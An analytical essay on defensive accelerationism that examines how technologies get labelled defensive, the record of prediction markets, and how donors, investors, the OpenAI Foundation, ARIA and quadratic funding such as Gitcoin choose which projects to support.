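Buterin admits that any classification of technologies as offensive, defensive or neutral will be imperfect. He considers nuclear weapons offensive and nuclear power neutral, and accepts that some other technologies could count as both offensive and defensive. He compares "defence" with "freedom", which he considers a useful word even though people argue about whether high taxes reduce freedom or increase it by removing some of life's risks.

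This is a good defence of the concept, but it does less to justify decisions based on it. People who disagree about what freedom requires can go to court or vote for a different government, but someone who disagrees with a d/acc fund about what is defensive has no comparable way to challenge its decision. Hardly anyone will object to a better smoke alarm, so people most need a way to challenge decisions about ambiguous technologies.

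Nielsen thinks it is surprisingly difficult to classify technologies as offensive or defensive, even when they aren't borderline cases. Many countries with nuclear weapons have described them as defensive. It doesn't work to call a technology offensive if one group can use it to kill people in another and defensive if the group can use it to save lives. A group that has a vaccine can withhold it and let the others die, but that obviously doesn't make the vaccine offensive.

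Buterin has a fairly good answer to Nielsen's vaccine example, where the danger comes from one group controlling the supply. D/acc is supposed to spread control as well as favour defence, and Buterin wants open-source vaccines that people can make locally, which would leave much less for anyone to withhold. This would still do little for a country without the equipment or trained staff to make them, but that seems a smaller problem than a monopoly.

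Nuclear weapons are harder to classify. A bomb is plainly a means of attack, yet a government may keep it only to deter an invasion. Buterin judges whether a technology is defensive by what it makes easier, while the government judges by how it intends to use it. Both are normal uses of the word, and a company selling armed drones could easily switch between them when it applies for funding.

Nielsen finds it clearer to ask whose interest a technology serves, though he thinks this is tricky too, because people who spread misinformation often sincerely believe they are helping their audience. The question has a practical advantage because it concerns particular people, whom a funder can ask.

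### Two ways to check a claim of defence

Buterin has since proposed two checks that might make the label harder to abuse. One, in *We should talk less about public goods funding* (2025), applies to projects that people build for national defence. He argues that if the builders would not feel comfortable open-sourcing a project, it may be good for their own country but is probably not good for the world. Weapons are his main example. The exceptions would probably be projects that are really about defence, such as decentralised farming, electricity and internet equipment that keeps people fed and connected in a crisis.

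This test could exclude things that Buterin has called defensive. An army would be unlikely to publish how its missile interceptors work, because attackers could use the information to defeat them. That counts in the test's favour, since a test that never produced an inconvenient result would be pointless. Buterin could reply that he only says "chances are", and that interceptors still benefit the cities they protect.

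The test can also fail defensive technologies and pass harmful ones. Companies that manufacture DNA can check orders against a list of dangerous sequences. This screening is clearly defensive, but publishing every detail of it might help somebody evade it. A developer who thinks AI should have no restrictions, meanwhile, may be comfortable releasing a model that helps criminals. Because the test relies on the builder's own comfort, reckless builders will find it easiest to pass. Buterin doesn't claim that being open source is enough. He would use funding mechanisms to choose which open projects deserve support, so the people who run or take part in those mechanisms still have to make the judgement.

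The other check is how hard it is to abuse a style of thinking to defend whatever you had already decided. Buterin discusses this property in *Galaxy brain resistance* (2025), whose title refers to internet slang for reasoning so elaborate that it arrives somewhere absurd. He compares it with falsifiability in science, because an argument that can justify anything doesn't support any particular conclusion. He thinks the long term is important, but arguments about the distant future do badly by this standard because people can tell appealing stories in which almost any project eventually proves worthwhile.

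Some of the arguments for d/acc's longer list are also weak. In 2023, Buterin suggested that settling other planets could be seen as d/acc, and that copying human minds onto computers would be the ultimate form of physical defence, because data is easier to back up than a body. The same kind of argument could classify a yacht as defensive because it protects its owner from pandemics. The argument for an air filter is much shorter, and a trial could show that it is wrong.

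Even so, this check would probably never exclude a technology by itself. It can show that the argument for calling brain-computer interfaces defensive is weak, but they might still be worth building, and somebody who wants to fund them can look for a better argument. To exclude anything, a funder would have to say beforehand what evidence would make it withdraw the label. Neither check requires this, and the person applying either one may want the project to go ahead.

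### Prediction markets as information defence

Prediction markets are a good test case because Buterin has favoured them since his first d/acc essay and there is now a lot of evidence about them. Traders buy and sell contracts that typically pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents suggests a probability of about 60%. Buterin counts these markets as info-defence because they can help people judge how significant an event is while it is still unfolding. In his imagined pandemic of 2042, a market gives a 60% chance of at least 10,000 cases, which is reason for a cautious person to take the news seriously.

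The factual case for prediction markets depends first on their accuracy. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) examines trading before the 2024 American election, using data supplied by Kalshi, a regulated exchange. Kalshi's election traders were 86% male and half were under 30, but its prices were more accurate than every forecast based on polls. Accuracy was measured by the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the result, so lower is better. In the national race, four large markets scored 0.166 to 0.185 and the polling models scored 0.241 to 0.252.

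The difference is smaller than it looks. A forecaster who gave Donald Trump a 50% chance every day would have scored 0.25, and one who gave him 59% would have scored about 0.17. This is nearly a single observation because Trump won once, and the seven battleground states add less evidence than they seem to because he won them all. In 24 contests for the House of Representatives, with less than $250,000 staked in total, a polling model beat Kalshi by 0.192 to 0.241. Accuracy also varies by subject. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), an analysis of 353 million trades, found that prices on political questions were persistently too close to 50%.

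An attacker may also try to move the price. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) ran an experiment on 817 markets on the site Manifold, where users could donate their winnings to charity. They randomly chose which prices to push up by five percentage points, which to push down by five, and which to leave alone. Other traders partly reversed the changes, but the effects were still visible 60 days later. Markets were harder to manipulate if they had more traders or if another site offered a price for the same question. A follow-up with a currency that users could exchange for dollars gave broadly similar results. A market on a presidential election is therefore fairly safe, but one on whether a small town's water is contaminated might mislead people just when they need it.

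Prediction markets have a worse record on insider trading. A White House teleprompter operator made about $100,000 on Kalshi by betting on what the president would say, according to *I Championed Prediction Markets. Look What They've Become* (Platypus Economics, 2026), whose author helped make the intellectual case for these markets. *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that a soldier faces charges of turning $33,000 into more than $400,000 with bets on the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, argues that the markets can help catch insiders because trading is transparent, according to *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading* (Stephanie, 2026).

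Insider trading is an especially hard case for information defence because it can make prices more accurate. A soldier who knows about a raid and bets on it improves the forecast for everyone else, including the people about to be raided. Landymore (2026) argues in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* that the markets are broadcasting such secrets to the world. A civilian near the target may welcome the warning, but another soldier may die because of it. We can't decide which of them the technology should protect by collecting more data on accuracy.

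The companies have also added to the confusion that info-defence is supposed to reduce. Masnick (2026) discussed a Wall Street Journal investigation that found influencers hired by Polymarket, Kalshi's main rival, had faked winning bets. *Kalshi Asks Influencers to Take Down Sponsored Conspiracy Posts* (Pearl, 2026) described how people with paid links to Kalshi spread conspiracy theories about the Los Angeles mayoral election. Kalshi had those posts removed, while similar ones associated with Polymarket seemed to stay up.

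Buterin has noticed some of these problems. In February 2026 he said he was "starting to worry" that prediction markets relied too much on uninformed speculators and on sports and short-term cryptocurrency bets, and he urged the platforms to build tools that help people insure themselves against rising prices. He is also an investor in Polymarket, according to The Block's *Polymarket investor Vitalik Buterin says prediction markets need to stop catering to 'dumb opinions'*. He deserves credit for criticising an industry he has money in, but his investment is a good reason for someone else to judge whether the markets are defensive.

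Neither of his checks would have revealed much of this, because a company could comfortably publish a prediction market's code, and the original argument was short and plausible. The trouble came from what people bet on and how the companies found customers. Applying the label to particular uses would be more accurate. A busy market on the spread of flu, based on public hospital data, could fairly count as information defence, but a market on next week's military operations probably shouldn't.

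### Whether experts should decide

Judging whether a technology is defensive takes a lot of knowledge, which is the best argument for leaving the decision to experts. A virologist may see that a method for testing vaccines would also help someone make a virus more infectious, but most voters would not. If a wrong decision could kill thousands of people, it seems irresponsible to give everyone an equal say.

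This argument is largely right about the factual questions. A fund that ignored virologists and relied on a popular vote about virology would deserve little trust. But experts can agree and still be wrong. Buterin complains that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. Classifying a technology as defensive also takes several kinds of expertise. A virologist may know little about how armies or criminals behave, and may have a personal interest in seeing virology funded.

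The argument for deferring to experts is much weaker on questions of values. The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for concluding that people should be in charge because they know better. A doctor may know far more than a patient about an operation and still have no right to perform it against the patient's will. Estlund also thinks people can reasonably disagree about who the moral experts are, even if some exist.

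Chauncey Starr, the engineer who wanted technologists in a democracy only to measure risks, gave an example in which comparing harms requires a value judgment. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* explains that, on one way of valuing harm, disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each, although the number of lost days is the same. Someone comparing a vaccine that has rare but severe side effects with one that gives everybody a day of fever has to decide whether to value harm this way. They can learn from medical training how common each effect is, but not how much worse it is to concentrate the harm on a few people.

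Starr did not fully follow his own rule. He recommended limiting the risk from nuclear power to about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people normally accept in everyday life. This recommendation went beyond measurement, because people may accept a risk from driving that they would refuse from a reactor somebody else built near their home. An engineer's proposal was still useful, and it did not usurp anyone's authority, because regulators and elected representatives could reject it.

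Experts could have a similar role in d/acc. They could publish their reasons for calling a technology defensive, keeping their estimates separate from their assumptions about whose harm matters and how much. Other experts could then challenge the estimates, and the people affected could challenge the assumptions. For example, a panel might report that a camera network would probably prevent 100 deaths a year, and that it called the network defensive because it judged preventing those deaths to be worth the loss of privacy. Residents could dispute that judgment without training in epidemiology.

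## Donors, founders and investors as selectors

Much of the money for defensive technology comes from donors and investors who fund projects they find convincing, without an expert panel whose published reasons residents could dispute. Quadratic funding, which gives extra subsidy to projects that attract many small donations, is meant to open this choice to more people. The funders below choose projects themselves or share the choice with people they have picked.

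### Gifts that one person directs

Buterin's largest gifts came from tokens he hadn't asked for. The makers of Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency, sent him about half of all their tokens as a publicity stunt. By the spring of 2021, his share seemed to be worth billions. In May he transferred more than 50 trillion of the tokens, along with some similar coins, to a fund for India's Covid crisis. McGregor, Lau and Mukherji (2021), in *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India’s COVID-19 crisis?*, gave the donation an estimated value of $1.2 billion, more than foreign governments had sent. He destroyed most of the tokens he didn't give away.

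Such estimates assume that the tokens can be sold at the current price, but that price falls when one holder tries to sell trillions of them. The Indian fund, CryptoRelief, raised a little over $400 million, according to CoinGape. Early in 2022 it returned $100 million of this to Buterin, who used it to set up a charity, Balvi. Blockworks' *Buterin, Nailwal double down on funding Covid-19 research* reported a further $90 million for Covid research, again through Buterin.

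$190 million from CryptoRelief, a relief fund for India, went to Covid research that the donor, Buterin, selected. There was a good case for this, because the research could help Indians as well as everybody else, and India's strict rules on foreign donations made it hard for CryptoRelief to spend quickly. But two founders of cryptocurrency projects, Buterin and CryptoRelief's Sandeep Nailwal, decided how to weigh the needs of Indian hospitals against those of laboratories.

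Balvi can still choose to share its power. It gave a grant to the Patient-Led Research Collaborative, a group of researchers who have Long Covid, and a panel of patients chose which studies the money would support. These patients had more say than most people affected by d/acc projects get, but only because Buterin's fund offered it, and future groups of patients have no right to the same treatment.

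The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with AI and other threats to humanity, received another large gift of Shiba Inu tokens, which it valued at about $665 million. Buterin has since said he expected the institute to raise only a small fraction of that sum. He has also distanced himself from its turn towards political campaigning, which he fears could produce heavy-handed solutions. The institute's staff can reply that AI has advanced much faster than anyone expected in 2021, and that AI companies also spend heavily on lobbying. Buterin could not take the tokens back. Giving without conditions frees the recipient from the donor's control, but it gives the public no control over either of them.

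Buterin also funds technology from his own holdings. In January 2026 he said he had set aside 16,384 ETH, Ethereum's currency, for open-source hardware and software that users can check for themselves. It was worth roughly $45 million at the time, and he planned to spend it over several years. He gave another 256 ETH to the messaging projects Session and SimpleX Chat. According to CryptoSlate's *Inside Vitalik’s 256 ETH grants*, both try to hide what people write and who is writing to whom.

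Choosing to support private messaging is a value judgment, even though it looks like a technical choice. Leaving no traces helps both a journalist's source and a fraudster, and people disagree about how much crime to tolerate to protect the source. But nobody has to install a messaging app like Session, so Buterin needs less authority to fund it than he would to change the air in a school.

### Judges whom the funder picks

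Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype whom Buterin thanked in his first d/acc essay, takes advice on his giving through a fairly elaborate process. Twelve evaluators, called recommenders, helped to direct his money in 2025, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. The fund doesn't describe itself as a d/acc fund, but it pays for several kinds of defence that Buterin favours. SecureDNA, which screens orders for dangerous genetic sequences, was due to receive $1.5 million, and the forecasting site Metaculus $750,000.

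The recommenders estimate how much good each additional dollar for an application would do. Suppose a recommender thinks the first $100,000 for a DNA-screening project would do nine units of good and the next $100,000 only four, while the first $100,000 for a forecasting site would do six. With $200,000 to direct, this recommender would give each project $100,000. Tallinn separately states how much he values deferring to each recommender, and software combines these numbers into suggested grants. The recommenders discuss and revise their figures, and Tallinn can make final adjustments. He can also make grants that the process didn't endorse.

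The system favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about, so a strange but promising idea can get money even if eleven people find it dull. This is sensible when the worst outcome is wasted money, but more dangerous when a project might harm outsiders, because one enthusiast may outweigh several people who have seen a real problem. In 2025 the biotechnology company Ovelle Bio was due to get $667,000 although at least two recommenders publicly disowned the recommendation. The fund deserves credit for marking such disagreements, which most foundations do not disclose.

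In 2025 the fund recommended $34.33 million, well above its estimate of $10 million to $20 million. The excess came largely from its "Freedom Track", for which it had expected to recommend $2 million to $4 million. Three of the fund's twelve recommenders, one of them anonymous, worked on that track, and they recommended $13.99 million, or about 41% of the total. The three on the "Fairness Track" recommended $1.8 million, slightly less than planned.

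The judges also come from the field they judge. Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, two of the named recommenders, lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was due to receive $1.607 million. All but $46,000 of that came from the Freedom Track, where neither was a judge, so the award doesn't mean they rewarded themselves. But in a field this small, it will be hard to find judges who know the work well and have no ties to the applicants.

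Tallinn influences the selection before the recommenders see any applications. For the 2026 round, in which the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million, applicants normally had to win a small preliminary grant first. Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers chooses who approves these grants, and the approvers may stay anonymous. Tallinn also helps draw up the list of possible recommenders. That year the fund added rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, partly to reach organisations it had not supported before. The self-enhancement round covers technology for raising human intelligence, which many people would find much more controversial than a virus test.

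Two donors who look independent from outside can also share recipients, advisers and even money. The Future of Life Institute was a funder alongside Tallinn in the second half of 2023 (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). Most of the institute's wealth came from Buterin's tokens, so some of Buterin's money may well have reached projects through the same process as Tallinn's.

The investment firm Entrepreneurs First chooses people before they have a company. In *Introducing def/acc at EF* (2024), its co-founder Matt Clifford announced a London programme for founders of defensive companies, which he ran himself. The firm paid participants' living expenses for 12 weeks while they looked for partners and ideas, in return for an option to invest. If it invested, it put in $125,000 for 8% of the company and another $125,000 that would convert into shares later. Under the firm's more recent general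 terms, an investment committee decides whether to invest.

Unlike donors, investors need a company to be capable of making money. This can be useful, because a hospital that pays for security software has shown that it wants the product, and grant committees usually lack that evidence. But investors will tend to reject defences that protect people who can't pay, or that protect everyone at once so that nobody has much reason to pay. The need for revenue may also change a product after the investment. For example, a company that sells sewage tests to health authorities could adapt them for the police if the police pay more.

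Clifford thinks that better defensive technology is "close to a free lunch". He suggests that Annie Jacobsen's book about an imagined nuclear war would end happily after a few pages if missile defence were better. But a missile shield could also be quite dangerous, since it may tempt its owner to strike first. Clifford's view matters more than most readers' because he was choosing whom to back.

The experienced advisers he announced included Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google; Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic; Kate Bingham, who had chaired Britain's Vaccine Taskforce; and Patrick Vallance, who had been the British government's chief scientific adviser. Microsoft supplied cloud computing credits. The advisers could probably spot a bad vaccine company quickly, but they were less likely to notice what a nurse or a small clinic would want from a good one.

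### A funder that AI made rich

The OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, is far larger than any of these. It began 2025 with about $14 million and ended the year with rights and shares worth about $167 billion, which made it the richest charity in the United States, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

One of the OpenAI Foundation's main programmes is "AI resilience", or work to help society withstand the dangers of AI. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, named four initial areas: engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. The first two overlap heavily with defensive accelerationism, including work on protective equipment and cleaner indoor air. Zaremba wrote that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience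 grants. It expected to spend $25 billion on resilience and disease research combined over the coming years.

The OpenAI Foundation has spent only a small part of its wealth so far. In 2025 it awarded about $41 million, roughly 0.025% of its assets at the end of that year. Over the eight months to December 2026 it approved $1 billion in commitments across all its programmes and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). American law requires most private foundations to spend about 5% of their assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion in this case, but the OpenAI Foundation isn't legally a private foundation. The comparison is also a little harsh because the foundation's shares are hard to sell and it received most of them late in 2025.

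Zaremba promised to share the $130 million in grants soon. The OpenAI Foundation's home page, which carried news up to 21 September 2026, still listed his essay as the latest item on resilience. The foundation has been much more open about other grants. On 1 October 2026, its *Supporting Communities* (2026) named 163 charities that would share $50 million to explore how AI could help their communities. The charities may spend the money as they like and don't have to use OpenAI's products. A reader could therefore find out more about a local arts centre's grant and its terms than about the programme meant to help prevent engineered pandemics.

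Some secrecy can be justified, since the details of a biological defence might help an attacker, but this would rarely be a reason to hide a grant's size or recipient.

The foundation also has an unusual conflict of interest. It gets richer as OpenAI grows, and it pays for protection against risks that OpenAI's products may increase. Zaremba wants independent institutions to evaluate AI models. If one of them concluded that OpenAI's next model was too dangerous to sell, the foundation would have paid for a report that could cost it billions. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the board in September 2026, which may make such a report easier to accept, but his expertise does not remove the need for an evaluator funded by someone else.

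### Five questions for four funders

The table puts the same questions to each. It treats the start-up programme as Clifford described it in 2024.

| | Balvi | Start-up programme | Tallinn's fund | OpenAI's foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criteria? | Buterin | Clifford | Tallinn publishes priorities, and recommenders add their own | The foundation's leaders |
| Who allocates the money? | Buterin, who sometimes delegates | The firm | Recommenders advise, Tallinn decides | The foundation |
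| Who is affected and can object? | Patients, a few of whom have chosen studies | Customers, who can refuse to buy | People the projects reach; organisers invite comments but may not answer | Anyone living with AI, mainly by complaining to state attorneys general |
| Can the choice be reversed? | Grants can stop, though money already spent is gone | Hardly, once others own the company | Recommenders change each round | Programmes can change, but the foundation's fortune stays tied to OpenAI |
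| Who answers for mistakes? | Buterin, through his reputation | Investors, who lose money | Tallinn and the named recommenders, through their reputations | The board, under the attorneys general of Delaware and California |

Loss of reputation is a real sanction for people who care what others think of them, as Buterin evidently does, but it works unevenly. A failed grant that nobody hears about does not harm the donor's reputation, and an anonymous recommender has no public reputation to lose. Investors are more certain to suffer for their mistakes, but only for commercial ones. A company can earn its investors a good return while selling the public an unreliable virus test.

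### Foundations as patient experimenters

The best-known defence of foundations in a democracy, by the political theorist Rob Reich, starts from a severe criticism of them. In *Just Giving* (2018), Reich observes that companies lose customers if they sell bad products and politicians can be voted out, but foundations have neither customers nor voters. The people who know a foundation's faults best are often its grantees, who tend not to criticise it because they want another grant.

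The public also pays for some of this power. Under the rules in force since 2026, an American in the top tax bracket who gives $1 million to charity and deducts all of it saves about $350,000 in tax, so the donor directs the full $1 million at a personal cost of about $650,000. People with low incomes usually get little or nothing from such deductions, so the state subsidises the preferences of the rich more generously. Among d/acc funders, this criticism applies directly to American charities, much less to firms buying shares, and to donors abroad only to the extent that their countries offer similar tax relief.

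Reich nevertheless thinks foundations can be justified by the same freedom from voters and customers that seemed to be their main defect. Companies avoid projects that take decades to become profitable, and politicians want results before an election, but a foundation can try something risky and wait. The public can then adopt successful experiments through democratic institutions, and taxpayers are spared most of the cost of failed ones.

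Andrew Carnegie's libraries show roughly how this could work. Carnegie paid for a building if the town supplied the land and promised to spend an amount equal to a tenth of his gift each year, from its own budget, on running the library. Elected councils could refuse the offer, and although many towns accepted, some did not.

This defence applies to d/acc only if funders publish what they learn, including their failures, and a public authority is free to accept or reject the result. SecureDNA comes close to meeting these conditions. Tallinn's money helps develop a screening system, companies that make DNA can try it, and governments can then decide whether to make screening compulsory. Similarly, Balvi may pay for a trial of a Long Covid treatment, but a medicines regulator decides whether doctors can prescribe it.

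The rest of Tallinn's list fits less well. The 2026 round requires recipients, by default, to release their intellectual property as open source, which makes their work much easier for others to check and adopt. But most of the 2025 grants were for "general support". Charities have reason to like such grants, because they can respond to events without asking permission, but the grants are a poor way to run an experiment, since nobody has said in advance what would count as failure. The fund publishes how much each organisation should get, but an account of what the previous year's money achieved would be more informative.

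Some of the money also goes to organisations that try to change public policy. The AI Policy Institute was due to receive $1.635 million in 2025, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund $772,000. Advocacy is a legitimate part of democratic life, and AI companies pay for plenty of it. But under Reich's defence, the public judges the donor's experiment, and that judgement is less independent if the donor also pays to influence it. Buterin's worry about the Future of Life Institute's campaigning is similar.

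D/acc's funders are not especially patient, either. Tallinn's preliminary grants usually arrive within a month of approval, and CryptoRelief sent money to Buterin partly because he could spend it faster. People who expect very powerful AI within a few years can hardly wait decades for a result. Speed is valuable, particularly in a pandemic, but that is a different argument from Reich's. Speed also leaves elected bodies less time to examine a technology before many people depend on it.

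A foundation that can afford only one pilot project needs a government to expand it, so the government decides whether that happens, but a foundation that can pay for the whole system may never have to ask. With $25 billion to spend, the OpenAI Foundation could equip a great many hospitals and schools without any legislature voting on the cost. A school board could still refuse the gift, though one with no money for basic repairs might not feel very free to do so.

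### The donor's power itself

That school board's position troubles critics who object to philanthropy for reasons beyond bad results. In *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), the political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings argues that even generous, effective giving can create unequal relationships. Recipients have to please the donor, who may substitute their own judgement for the recipients'. Many gifts are paternalistic in this way, even when nobody is forced to accept them.

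Suppose a foundation offers a clinic money for air filters but not for a second nurse, who the clinic's staff think would prevent more infections. Even if the foundation knows more about airborne viruses and is right, Saunders-Hastings would still object, because the people who run the clinic and use it have lost some control over their own priorities. An unrestricted grant of the same size would have avoided most of this problem. By this standard, the OpenAI Foundation's grants to local charities are better than a larger grant restricted to a fixed list of equipment.

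Theodore Lechterman is more concerned with the community as a whole. *The Tyranny of Generosity* (2022) argues that citizens should decide together what shapes their common life, and that private donors can displace those decisions even when they mean well. If a donor supplies a city's entire system for detecting viruses, the residents may get a better system than the council would have bought. But they lose the chance to decide how to spend a fair share of their common resources, and their habit of making such decisions may weaken.

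A defender of d/acc can answer that the council might have bought nothing. Many governments were badly prepared for Covid despite plenty of warnings, and keeping donors out of the budget would not help people who die in the next pandemic. This is a good reason to give when public bodies have neglected an urgent need, and Lechterman's argument would be hard to accept if it ruled out such giving. It is a much weaker reason to fund brain-computer interfaces or life extension, where delay is not obviously neglect and citizens may want something else.

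The reply also supports only the temporary use of private power. A donor who starts a virus-detection system because the council won't pay can offer the council control of it later. Carnegie's condition at least made towns responsible for their libraries. The emergency that justified a gift cannot indefinitely justify the funder keeping the data, the patents or the right to withdraw funding each year.

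Reich and these two critics disagree most about whether a public right to reject the result is enough. It is enough when people lose little by refusing, as with an optional messaging app. A poor school offered its only chance of clean air can't refuse so easily, and there the critics have the stronger argument. A donor could answer much of their objection by letting the school choose between several designs or spend the money on something else. Tallinn's process gives people outside the field no such choice, however fairly it treats applicants.

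### A public funder with a free hand

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a useful test of whether all this would improve if the state did the choosing, because it resembles d/acc's private funders in several ways. It backs ambitious research that may well fail, gives individual experts a lot of freedom, and had Clifford as its first chair.

Unlike private donors, ARIA has a mandate from Parliament, which created it by an Act in 2022. The government provided an initial £800 million. The Act allows ARIA to accept a high risk of failure and requires it to consider economic growth, scientific innovation and the quality of life in the United Kingdom, aims so broad that they rule out very little. In practice, programme directors, most of them scientists or engineers on fixed terms, develop the ideas and choose the projects, which include experiments on cooling the climate.

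Ministers appoint ARIA's chair but, by design, have little power to tell it what to fund outside matters of national security. The government believed that ordinary research agencies had become too cautious and bureaucratic, and it modelled ARIA on DARPA, the American defence agency that supported the early internet. It also exempted ARIA from the Freedom of Information Act, so citizens have no right under that Act to see the correspondence behind a grant.

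This is strange if public money is supposed to bring public control. British taxpayers have to fund ARIA, while nobody has to give Tallinn anything. ARIA publishes its directors' plans and invites comments, but the directors don't have to follow the comments, and the most likely commenters are researchers who hope for a grant. People who live near a proposed experiment may care just as much and never hear of the invitation.

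ARIA is still accountable in ways that Balvi and Tallinn's fund aren't. The government's auditor examines its accounts, and its annual report goes to Parliament, whose committees can question its leaders. The Act prevents ministers from closing it on their own authority for the first ten years, but Parliament could pass another Act at any time. A voter who dislikes one of ARIA's experiments can therefore seek change through a general election, but the election will be fought almost entirely over other subjects, and change would also require a new majority in Parliament and a minister willing to spend time on a small research agency. The experiment will probably be over by then.

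## Quadratic funding: letting small donors steer the money

Quadratic funding lets people outside a foundation or agency influence its grants more quickly than they could through a general election. A sponsor agrees in advance to follow a formula, so anyone who gives a dollar to a project also steers some of the sponsor's money towards it. *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, 2018) presents the design for sponsors who want to pay for public goods but don't know which ones people need. Its examples include open-source software, news media, city projects and election campaigns.

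Voluntary donations usually fund too few public goods, because people who will benefit anyway can wait for others to pay. Majority voting registers how many people want a project but not how much they want it, so a project that matters enormously to a small group may get nothing. Buterin and colleagues wanted anyone to be able to propose a project, as in a market, with a subsidy that grows as more people support it.

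### The formula

To find a project's total funding, you take the square root of each donation, add up the roots and square the result. If the donations are c₁, c₂ and so on, the total is (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)². The subsidy is this total minus the donations. A project with a single donor gets no subsidy, because squaring the square root gives back the original donation.

Suppose a sponsor offers a matching pool of $10,000, and two projects raise $100 each. Project A has 100 donors who give $1 each, and project B has four donors who give $25 each.

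| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Donations | $100 | $100 |
| Sum of the square roots | 100 × 1 = 100 | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| Total | $10,000 | $400 |
| Subsidy before scaling | $9,900 | $300 |
| Subsidy after scaling | about $9,706 | about $294 |

The subsidies total $10,200, slightly more than the pool, so the organiser scales both down by the same proportion. If the pool were $1,000, A would get about $971 and B about $29.

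Now suppose B's four donors pose as 100 people who give $1 each. B's subsidy before scaling also becomes $9,900, so A and B get $5,000 each. The four donors still spend only $100, but their project gains about $4,706, all of it taken from A.

The formula uses square roots to offset the temptation to let others pay. Before scaling, if one of A's 100 donors gives a little more, A's total rises by 100 times the extra amount, so giving more is worthwhile as long as an extra dollar for the project is worth at least a cent to that donor. If all 100 donors stop at that point, the last dollar is worth a dollar to them together, which is what it costs. B's total rises by only four times the extra amount, so its donors stop when an extra dollar is worth 25 cents to each of them, again a dollar in total.

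This works for any mixture of donations. Each donor stops giving when an extra dollar for the project is worth only a certain fraction of a dollar to them. That fraction is the square root of their own donation divided by the sum of the square roots of all donations. The fractions always add up to one, which is the core of the proof that quadratic funding is optimal, meaning that every project receives money until another dollar would produce less than a dollar's worth of benefit.

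### What the proof assumes

The proof relies on demanding assumptions: the organiser can tell people apart, donors decide independently and care only about their own benefit, and somebody covers the whole bill. It also assumes that society has distributed basic resources fairly, for example by giving everyone the same starting amount.

When donors have unequal resources, richer ones have more influence, though much less than in ordinary philanthropy. If one of A's donors gave $100 instead of $1, A's total before scaling would rise by $1,881. A new donor giving $1 would raise it by $201. Quadratic funding therefore falls between a market, where influence grows in proportion to spending, and an election, where spending shouldn't add any influence.

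No sponsor can cover an unlimited bill. Once the matching pool is fixed, every extra dollar of subsidy for one project comes out of another's grant. Buterin and colleagues suggest mixing their formula with ordinary unmatched donations so that the sponsor can control the cost. They calculate that this would underfund all widely supported projects by about the same factor, which at least keeps the choice between them fair. *Some thoughts on quadratic funding*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, argues that the scheme's drawbacks make it generally unattractive for philanthropy.

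The formula assumes that donors are selfish. In *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) proved that if donors also care about one another's benefit, the formula gives a project too much money. In their example, one project would benefit two people and another only one, but that one person has many friends who donate for his sake. As the number of friends grows, his project takes nearly the whole pool. Buterin and colleagues had noticed a similar paradox in their own scheme, which they designed to help communities form but which works properly only if the donors don't already have strong ties.

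This matters for d/acc because much of the support for defensive technology is altruistic. People fund masks or virus tests that will mainly protect strangers. Quadratic funding may still be a sensible way to divide money among such projects, but the proof does not show that it is the best way.

### Gitcoin's record

The main test of quadratic funding has been Gitcoin, a platform that began by funding open-source software, mostly for Ethereum. In each round, companies, foundations and wealthy individuals pay into a matching pool, usually of $50,000 to $200,000, and people have a limited time to donate to approved projects. Most rounds cap the share of the pool that one project can receive.

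Gitcoin's founder, Kevin Owocki, wrote in the August 2026 forum post *TEMP CHECK* that Gitcoin had directed $69 million to about 4,000 projects through 4 million transactions. That is roughly $17,000 per project. Some of the $69 million was probably the donors' own money, because Gitcoin has counted donations in its totals before. Gitcoin reported over 12,000 donors and 160,000 contributions in its ninth main round. The donors gave more than $1.3 million, or about $8 per contribution, and sponsors added $500,000.

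Twelve thousand donors is a lot for a private funding scheme. Tallinn's fund, by comparison, had twelve recommenders in 2025. But 12,000 is about the population of a small town, and the donors were self-selected.

The formula limited the influence of large donors. In the fifth round, in 2020, the trading service 1inch raised $58,566, mostly from one contribution, and received $7,893 from the pool. A security researcher known as samczsun raised $4,631 and received $15,704. The figures come from Buterin's review of the round, which HackerNoon republished as *Reviewing the Gitcoin Grants Round 5* (2020).

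Donors also found projects that the usual funders had passed over. Tornado Cash, a tool that hides where cryptocurrency came from, was one of the big winners of the fourth round, and the Ethereum Foundation had not funded it. Buterin thought this was a good sign, because the two funders could complement each other. But Gitcoin has always been the smaller funder. Most money for Ethereum's public goods still comes from traditional grant programmes, according to *Reforming ETH public goods funding in 2026+*, another post by Gitcoin's founder.

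### Fake donors and real friends

The scheme's greatest weakness is its vulnerability to Project B's trick, which programmers call a Sybil attack, after a book about a woman with multiple personalities. Buterin and colleagues accepted that if organisers can't control this kind of fraud, quadratic funding "simply cannot get off the ground". *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) argues that the problem also affects voting systems that give large token holders less than proportional power. If 100 tokens in one account count as 10 votes, a holder can put one token in each of 100 accounts and cast 100 votes instead.

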